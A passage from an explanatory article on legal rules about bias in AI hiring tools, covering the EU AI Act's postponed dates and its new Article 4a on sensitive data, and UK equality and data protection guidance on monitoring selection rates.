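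The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. That could discourage a developer from replacing a biased model if the replacement would bring the whole system under the rules.

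The same regulation makes bias easier to measure. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to employers and other organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use the data only if strictly necessary and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must protect the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

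The EU's data protection authorities had asked for these limits to remain strict, according to National Law Review. The extended permission doesn't require anyone to look for bias, but it will make it easier for a European employer to check its model's selection rates by race. In the US, by contrast, the EEOC is proposing to repeal record-keeping rules that make such checks possible.

### What UK regulators advise

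The AI Act does not apply within the UK, where the Equality Act covers decisions by both people and software. Public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, as *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* explains. The Court of Appeal did not require proof of bias when it held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex.

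The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, advised public bodies in 2022 that the duty also applies when they buy AI or pay someone else to run it. It recommends assessing how a system is likely to affect each protected group before using it, and monitoring the results afterwards. A council that bought the screening model would therefore need to check both the model's treatment of individuals and its selection rates.

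The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, warns in its 2023 guidance on AI that complying with equality law doesn't guarantee compliance with data protection law, or the reverse. In November 2024 it published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected attributes. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, a method the regulator considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias.

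An employer would do better to ask applicants directly and let them decline. UK data protection law specifically allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality between groups, but not to make decisions about a particular person. The employer could use this data to find out that its model passes 24% of group B and to test a version without postcodes, but not to move an individual applicant above the cut-off.
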